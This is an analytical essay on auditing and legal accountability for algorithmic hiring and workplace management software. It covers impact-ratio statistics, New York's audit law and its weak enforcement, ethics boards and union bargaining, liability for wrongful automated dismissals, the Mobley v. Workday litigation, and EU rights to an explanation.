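If 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women pass a screening test, the pass rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. Since 1978, American federal agencies have treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a rough sign of possible discrimination. If eight more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

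The New York law sets no minimum ratio. An employer must have a recent audit before using a tool, but may keep using one with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.40, unless another law forbids it. The ratio can also overstate or understate bias.

| Result | Women's impact ratio | What the ratio hides |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women pass | 0.75 | Chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time |
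| 98% of men and 90% of women pass | 0.92 | Women fail five times as often as men |
| Employer A passes 100 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women, and employer B passes 30 of 100 men and 100 of 200 women | 1.00 for both employers together | The ratio is 0.60 for women at A and 0.60 for men at B |
| The software picks people at random | About 1.00 | The software is useless |

With the original 900 applicants, chance would produce such a gap only about once in 500, so an auditor should report the numbers of people as well as the ratio. The third row shows how a vendor that pools its customers' results can pass an audit even though its software disadvantages people at particular employers, as apparently happened in the Stanford study of 156 employers.

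Tools that give scores create another problem, because the city's method compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Women score above the median at 0.85 times the men's rate, which looks acceptable. But if the employer interviews only the top 10%, it invites women at 0.70 times the men's rate.

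A ratio can't show whether the software chose the right people or why the rates differ. A low ratio might come from a biased test or from a real difference in qualifications among the applicants. Even a high ratio leaves out people the job advertisement never reached. The law also doesn't require auditors to compare age groups or people with and without disabilities.

### Few audits and weak enforcement

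Very few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.80.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers make that judgement themselves, and outsiders cannot easily check it. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its recruiters make the decisions, so we can learn little about the tools in general from the good results in published audits.

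In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

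The department had relied largely on complaints and received only two about hiring software in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department. According to a summary of the audit that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them, so most would have had no reason to call.

Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has more money, more staff and a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The warning covers the department's work in general, so cases about hiring tools may not increase. The Roosevelt Institute proposes that California require employers to register every automated management tool in a public database. A similar register in New York would let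 inspectors check a list of tools for missing audits, though employers could still claim that their software did not belong on it.

### Should companies have their own ethics boards?

Some people would rather copy the ethics review system used for research. In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo suggested that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", modelled on university ethics boards, to examine their experiments on customers. A company could set up a similar board for software that manages its staff. Before a warehouse started using software to flag idle workers, the board could ask whether 30 minutes is a fair limit, what happens when equipment breaks, and who can stop the system. It could also require the company to try the software at one site first and compare the results with those at a site without it, which impact assessments rarely require.

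The strongest argument for such a board is that it would review systems before they can do harm and could consider whether they are fair, while a company's lawyers mainly consider whether they are legal. The board could also apply what it learned from one system to the next, while personnel managers who buy a scoring tool every few years seldom have enough experience to do so.

Company ethics boards have a discouraging record, though the best-known examples examined products, not staff software. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and abolished it about a week later, after employees protested one of its members. In 2019 Axon, the maker of Tasers, followed its board's advice not to put facial recognition on police body cameras. But in 2022 it announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools, shortly after most of the board had opposed even a limited trial of such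 drones with the police. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

These cases may give too gloomy a picture, because a board that quietly persuades its company to drop a bad system does not make the news. They still show how much an advisory board depends on the company's goodwill. A university that abolished ethics review would have to stop its federally funded research on people, whereas Google lost nothing comparable when it dissolved its council. A board overseeing software that manages staff would therefore need a written right to reject systems, members from outside the company, and members chosen by staff. Even then, the company could close the board unless a law or contract prevented it.

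### The case for bargaining

Aloisi and De Stefano instead want unions to negotiate over both the introduction and the design of such software. They argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence. Union members can also refuse to accept a contract and may be able to strike, which gives a union leverage that an ethics board lacks.

Unions have already won limits of this kind. For years, the contract between the American delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union has barred the company from dismissing a driver based solely on GPS data, except in cases of dishonesty. California enacted a comparable rule for other employees only in 2026, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill.

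The Roosevelt Institute proposes joint committees of managers and workers, based partly on existing health and safety committees. They would meet regularly, receive the employer's risk assessments and vendor documents, and have the right to conduct their own investigations. Every quarter they would see the software's results, broken down by type of decision and, where the law allows, by group. Unions could prepare for negotiations by collecting the disclosures that individual workers can obtain under California's privacy rules. Comparing thousands of explanations of workers' scores could reveal patterns that are hard to see in a single one, such as the software penalising everyone on the night shift.

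Bargaining also leaves out most private-sector employees in the United States, since only about 6% belong to a union. Even in unionized workplaces, it is unsettled whether employers must negotiate over algorithmic management as such. The Supreme Court left the question open for automation in 1981, saying that such decisions would depend on "their particular facts", but the National Labor Relations Board held in 2024 that workplace surveillance technology affecting working conditions triggers a duty to bargain. A union may also give up protection against software in exchange for higher pay. Its members might want that, but it would leave a faulty system in place.

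Job applicants have even less to gain from bargaining, because they do not vote in union elections. The retail chain's current staff might not care how it rejected 340 applicants. The German experiment, which Aloisi and De Stefano cite in support of participation, tested consultation, so it supports involving workers early but cannot show that giving them a veto would work equally well.

Bargaining seems the better starting point for software that manages existing staff, because workers know the job and have a reason to keep checking the software. They could bargain for a review committee that includes outside experts. Hiring software still needs an outside examiner, because nobody in the bargaining represents the applicants it rejects.

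### Annual assessments and their cost

Adams-Prassl proposes a compromise between self-assessment and outside control. Every employer that uses algorithmic management would assess each year how it affects pay, hours, promotion, access to work, and physical and mental health. The employer would have to consult workers' representatives, record their views and explain what it changed in response. Representatives and regulators would receive the full assessment, which would also be published with trade secrets removed.

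Under the proposal, the employer would still judge its own system, and nobody would automatically have the power to stop it. But the employer would find it harder to hide a bad result from people who work with the software every day and can read the whole assessment. An annual review also catches changes that an assessment before launch cannot, such as managers raising a target three times after launch.

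Employers can reasonably object to the cost and the overlap. *La gestion algoritmica de personas y sus reglas* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, describes the new demands on Spanish personnel departments as highly complex. These departments must inform works councils and individual employees separately, arrange human control and explain automated decisions.

There are few reliable figures on the cost of explaining an algorithm to staff. In its memorandum on the Spanish decree, the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social cites European Commission estimates of €18 to €153 for each new or revised written statement in small and medium-sized companies, and €10 to €45 in larger ones. These estimates date from 2017 and cover a full statement of employment terms, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of explaining an algorithm. An employer would bear much of that cost only once per system,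 because it can give the same explanation to everyone the software manages in the same way.

Small employers have more reason than large ones to object to the cost of an annual assessment. If it took 80 hours at €60 an hour, it would cost €4,800, which is €2.40 per employee in a company of 2,000 people but €240 in a company of 20. A law could let the vendor prepare the common parts and exempt simple tools, such as a rota app that only records swaps. In a large warehouse, an annual review that compared idle-time flags with maintenance records could reveal the conveyor problem for every worker on the line at once, which would probably cost less than investigating the same mistake separately in each dismissal.

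## Who answers for a wrong decision?

Even a carefully examined system will sometimes lead an employer to dismiss the wrong person. Somebody then has to explain the decision, correct it and pay for the harm. Deciding who is responsible is harder when the software learned its own rules, because everyone involved can say they did not choose the result.

### The responsibility gap

People ordinarily hold the operator responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer for one with a defect. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn fit neither case. His argument has four premises:

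1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. In more and more situations nobody can supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has better information than the supervisor, or would cost too much to watch.
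4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concludes that machines will cause more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong.

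The usual reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, which says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. For employers this seems to be the main point, though he calls it a different one. In the earlier fraud example, an employer could work out in advance that 84% of the flagged workers would be innocent. If it closed all their accounts automatically, it would be responsible for the result, even though it could not have named one innocent worker beforehand. An employer that knows the error rate knows enough to decide whether it should check the flags, although Matthias thinks error rates are no help because they guarantee nothing about a single case.

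The first premise is also too strict as a claim about the law, which Matthias mostly treats together with morality. Employers routinely pay for harm their staff carelessly cause at work, even if no manager could have foreseen it. If the vendor, the employer and the reviewer all took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame for a mistaken dismissal, but the employer may still owe the worker her wages.

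Much workplace software falls outside the argument anyway. A rule that flags 30 idle minutes does exactly what somebody told it to do.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame for an automated system's decision can also fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

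Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers soon blamed human error. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from a reading that was wrong. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects to an account that leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

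She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was plainly at fault, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture.

A recruiter who confirms a wrong rejection after 38 seconds could easily be in the same position. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same time, information and authority would have noticed the mistake. If most would have missed it, disciplining her won't help the next applicant, because the next recruiter will also have only 38 seconds.

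### One dismissal, from vendor to worker

Suppose the conveyor jams at a warehouse in Leeds instead of Fresno. The software records 47 idle minutes for a worker with three years' service and flags her for the third time. A personnel officer opens only the scanner log and approves the dismissal.

| Who | Duty | Record that could prove a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Supply software that does what the contract and manual describe | Manual, test results, list of changes | The employer can claim under the contract, but the worker usually cannot |
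| Employer | Have a fair reason and investigate reasonably | Dismissal file, maintenance log | Compensation or, rarely, reinstatement |
| Personnel officer | Review the case with reasonable care | Log of what she opened, and her caseload | Retraining or discipline, seldom personal liability |
| Worker | Give her side, appeal and claim in time | Messages, shift notes, colleagues' statements | She may lose some or all of her compensation if she does not |

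The vendor's liability depends largely on what it told the employer. If the vendor warned in the manual that the software cannot recognise equipment failures, and the employer never connected the software to the maintenance system, the fault is the employer's. If the vendor promised that such failures would not count, the employer can claim for breach of contract, though the contract may limit the amount. Suppose the vendor charges £3 a month for each of 200 workers and caps its liability at a year's fees, or £7,200. If the same fault leads to three awards of £15,000, the employer pays £37,800 of the £45,000 itself.

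The worker has no contract with the vendor. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software put on the market from 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property and lost data, but a similar worker in an EU country who had lost only her wages could not. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

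The employer therefore bears the most responsibility. An employment tribunal would ask whether the employer investigated reasonably, and the maintenance log would damage its case because anyone could have checked it. Even if the officer's look at the scanner log satisfied data protection law, the employer could still lose the unfair dismissal claim.

In Fresno, the same worker would probably recover much less. Her employer needs no reason to dismiss her, so a misleading flag does not by itself entitle her to lost wages, and SB 947 adds only a small penalty that she cannot directly sue for. Her case would be stronger if she had been in the toilet because of a disability, since the employer might then have had to make allowances for it. An employer can't escape a discrimination claim just by blaming the software. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that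 Connecticut has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence to such claims since October 2026.

The personnel officer answers mainly to her employer. British equality law can make an individual employee liable for discrimination, but American federal law generally does not, partly because judges did not want to expose employees of limited means to liability. The log shows that she opened only one file, which might count against her. But if it also shows that she had 60 flags to clear in a seven-hour day, or seven minutes for each, it is evidence against whoever set her workload.

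The worker has only a few months to bring a claim. If she unreasonably skips the employer's appeal procedure, the tribunal can cut her compensation by up to a quarter. It can also raise her compensation by up to a quarter if the employer unreasonably ignored the official code on disciplinary procedures. Her best evidence might be a text message sent to her supervisor when the conveyor stopped.

### Mobley v. Workday

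The American case against Workday is the main test of whether a vendor must answer directly to the people its software rejects. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software, got none of them, and often received rejections within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

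Federal discrimination laws apply to employers, a term that includes "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that companies made Workday their agent by handing it part of their hiring. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to rewrite it. In July 2024 she rejected his claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday was an employment agency. She let him continue with claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

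In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Lin contrasted Workday with a company that sells spreadsheets. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company has only supplied a tool. Workday's software, according to the complaint, recommended some candidates and rejected others. The order also quotes Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates, meaning closing their applications.

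An agent normally acts under the control of the person who appointed it, but employers cannot see how Workday's software reaches its scores. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that employers still have control because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract, and that a right to control counts even if nobody uses it. This is only partly persuasive, because customers can end their contracts with almost any supplier. Workday must therefore differ from the spreadsheet company in how much of the decision its software makes.

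Chang accepts this and proposes to judge recommendation software by how recruiters use it. He would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software, but not if they treat its advice as one consideration among several. The earlier experiments showed that a low override rate alone is not enough to tell which case applies. Chang also notes that California's civil rights rules now define an agent in much the same way as Lin did. He treats the agreement between Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers as independent support, but the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling and the lawyers were arguing for their client.

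In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination" was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In July she extended the action to cover features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024.

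Workday then argued that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive, but Lin rejected it in March 2026. Bussing agrees with her in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, because otherwise applicants could hardly challenge a hiring policy that excludes older people. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, so the appeals court above her has not yet considered it.

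The case grew in June. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin allowed claims under California law even from applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people based on indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday says the claims are false and that its technology assesses only qualifications.

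More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent much larger classes, with claims about race, sex and disability as well as age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse those classes and break up the existing collective. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and applicants report rejection or silence from both groups.

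That is a real weakness, because fewer than a fifth of those employers were using the software at issue. But it does not show that the software is fair, since most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful anyway. To find out, someone would have to compare how often older and younger applicants passed at the 112 employers, but the data Workday handed over contain no ages. Workday has tested its products for bias, but in June a judge ruled that legal privilege protects the results, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Bussing advises employers to monitor their hiring for bias and to involve a lawyer to "protect the information".

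Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue separately, and few are likely to spend years in court over one lost job application. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Vendors object that holding them liable as agents would cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies have faced similar liability for decades, and that vendors and customers can divide the cost by contract. Holding vendors liable also makes practical sense because they can find a bias that appears only across many customers and correct it for all of them, whereas a single employer may never notice it.

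### The right to an explanation

A person who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot easily show that it was wrong. The most important European ruling on this arose after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. When she asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, for the reasons, it told her little, and some of what it said suggested that her credit was good.

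In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every computing step is enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

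If the warehouse were in Leipzig, a useful explanation might be that the software recommended dismissal because it counted 47 idle minutes on Tuesday, and would not have done so at 30 or fewer. The worker could then reply that the conveyor had been broken for 35 of those minutes. But this right to an explanation covers only decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, so an employer may avoid it by proving that a person was meaningfully involved.

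Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who believes such a decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Workers and applicants can probably rely on it only from December 2027, like the Act's other rules for employment systems.

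An explanation under Article 86 may be less detailed than one under the Austrian ruling. An employer could tell an applicant, "The software ranked you low, and our recruiter agreed after reading your application." That describes the system's role but gives her nothing to dispute. Even a clear explanation can reveal a foolish rule without giving her any way to change it.

### What a usable record contains

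An employer can explain a decision only if it kept the evidence. For the dismissal in Leeds, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Idle-time module 4.2, installed on 3 March | Whether the calculation changed between her first flag and her third |
| Inputs | Scanner data for three shifts, no maintenance data | That the software had no information about the conveyor |
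| Score | 47 idle minutes | Whether someone else gets the same result from the same data |
| Threshold | 30 minutes, chosen by the warehouse manager | Who set the limit |
| Reviewer | Personnel officer, with 60 flags to clear that day | Whether she had the authority and the time |
| Reasons | "Log confirms idle time" | That she only repeated the software's finding |
| Time | Opened at 14:02, approved at 14:08 | That nobody spoke to the worker in between |

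The software should automatically record the model version, inputs and times. The reviewer should write her reasons before she approves the decision, because reasons written only after a complaint are weak evidence of why she approved it. The vendor also needs to keep old versions of the model, because nobody can check an old score without the version that produced it.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many disputes. The proposed classes in the Workday case, for example, cover six years of applications. California's civil rights rules are more realistic, since they require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

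If records show how long a reviewer spent on each file, an employer can also use them to make her work faster. The employer could reasonably agree with its staff to use the records for disputes and for testing the process, but not for measuring individual productivity.

### Who answers in research

In the insomnia trial, the chatbot may tell participants to spend less time in bed, a standard treatment that makes people sleepier at first. Suppose the ethics board approved a minimum of five hours, but the chatbot tells one participant, a nurse, to spend only four hours in bed. She falls asleep while driving home from a night shift and breaks her leg.

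The investigator must follow the approved plan and promptly report unexpected problems that put participants at risk. The hospital has promised the federal government that its research will comply with the rules, so it cannot treat the accident as a private matter between the nurse and the investigator. The board can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. The board must give its reasons and report the suspension to the investigator, the hospital and the government.

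Regulators can go further and halt research across an institution. After Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, the federal research protection office halted nearly all the university's federally funded research on people. Much of it resumed within days, under a plan to correct the faults. The halt affected hundreds of studies unrelated to the death, but it gave every department a reason to care about the ethics board. The Food and Drug Administration can also bar an investigator from testing unapproved drugs and devices.

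None of these sanctions pays the nurse's medical bills. Under the Common Rule, researchers whose study involves more than minimal risk must tell participants whether they will receive compensation or treatment if they are injured, but the researchers may lawfully offer neither. A consent form cannot make the nurse give up her right to sue, but she would generally have to prove negligence or a defective product. The records would matter here too, especially those showing the version of the chatbot, the message about four hours and whether any therapist read it in time.

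Injured participants in the EU have better protection in some studies. Member states must have arrangements, such as insurance, to compensate people harmed in drug trials and in clinical investigations of medical devices. These requirements may not cover a psychology experiment with a chatbot. A few American institutions, including the University of Washington, run their own compensation programmes. Compensation for the same injury can therefore depend on the country, the funder or how the law classifies the software.

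### A right to a human decision?

The GDPR's limits on automated decisions descend from a French law of 1978, and their defenders still argue over why a person should decide. One argument is that an employer that ends someone's livelihood without any person considering her case violates her dignity by treating her as an item to be sorted. Another is that a manager can consider reasons the rules didn't anticipate, such as a broken conveyor that means the 30-minute rule makes no sense that day. A third is that a manager is answerable, because a tribunal can question her about what she believed and why, but can't question software that way.

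In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that such arguments justify a general right to one. He considers accuracy, participation, reason-giving and wider effects on society, and finds that none of them supports the right in every case. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. Software is well calibrated when its probabilities match what happens, so if it gives each of 100 workers a 30% chance of having committed fraud, about 30 of them have committed it. Huq wrote mainly about governments, but his challenge applies to employers as well.

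Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, objects to a single rule for fields as different as lending, healthcare and employment. He argues that European courts and regulators have disagreed even on basic questions, and that adding a person can make decisions worse. He proposes that people help design a system, challenge its individual decisions and regularly review its overall effects. But he would allow bans on automating particular decisions, such as dismissal.

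Both men have a point about the retail chain's 340 rejected applicants. Their right to a human decision was so badly enforced that it only got them someone clicking to confirm the rejections. A right to a well-tested decision would require the chain to show that its personality test predicts who will be a good trainee. If it could not, every applicant would benefit, including those who never complained. The dignity argument is also weaker here than it sounds, because a recruiter who skims a CV for 38 seconds shows the applicant little respect. In the Philippine hiring experiment, most applicants given the choice preferred an AI interviewer, though people still decided whom to hire.

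Good average results are not enough to justify dismissals. Suppose that well-tested software recommends 1,000 dismissals and is right about 970 of them. The other 30 workers lose their jobs unfairly, and the system's 97% accuracy does not justify that to them. If managers hear every worker first, catch half of the mistakes and wrongly overturn 5% of the sound recommendations, 15 people keep jobs they would have lost unfairly, and about 48 keep jobs even though the employer had grounds to dismiss them. The hearings produce more errors than they correct, but they are still worthwhile if unfairly losing a job is more than about three times as bad as an employer keeping someone it had grounds to dismiss, which seems a modest assumption.

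One person can sometimes answer for many decisions. A director who approved the personality test, chose the pass mark and saw the error rates could answer for all 340 rejections, and would probably have better information than the recruiter. But the director could not explain to the worker in Leeds why nobody checked the conveyor.

Huq's alternative depends on people outside the company being able to see the test results, but a vendor may be able to keep them secret, as Workday has so far done with its bias tests. Without outside access, an applicant with a right to a well-tested decision would have to trust that the company had tested anything, much as applicants now have to trust that a recruiter opened their file. Testing is also difficult because an employer cannot easily measure calibration for applicants it never hired.
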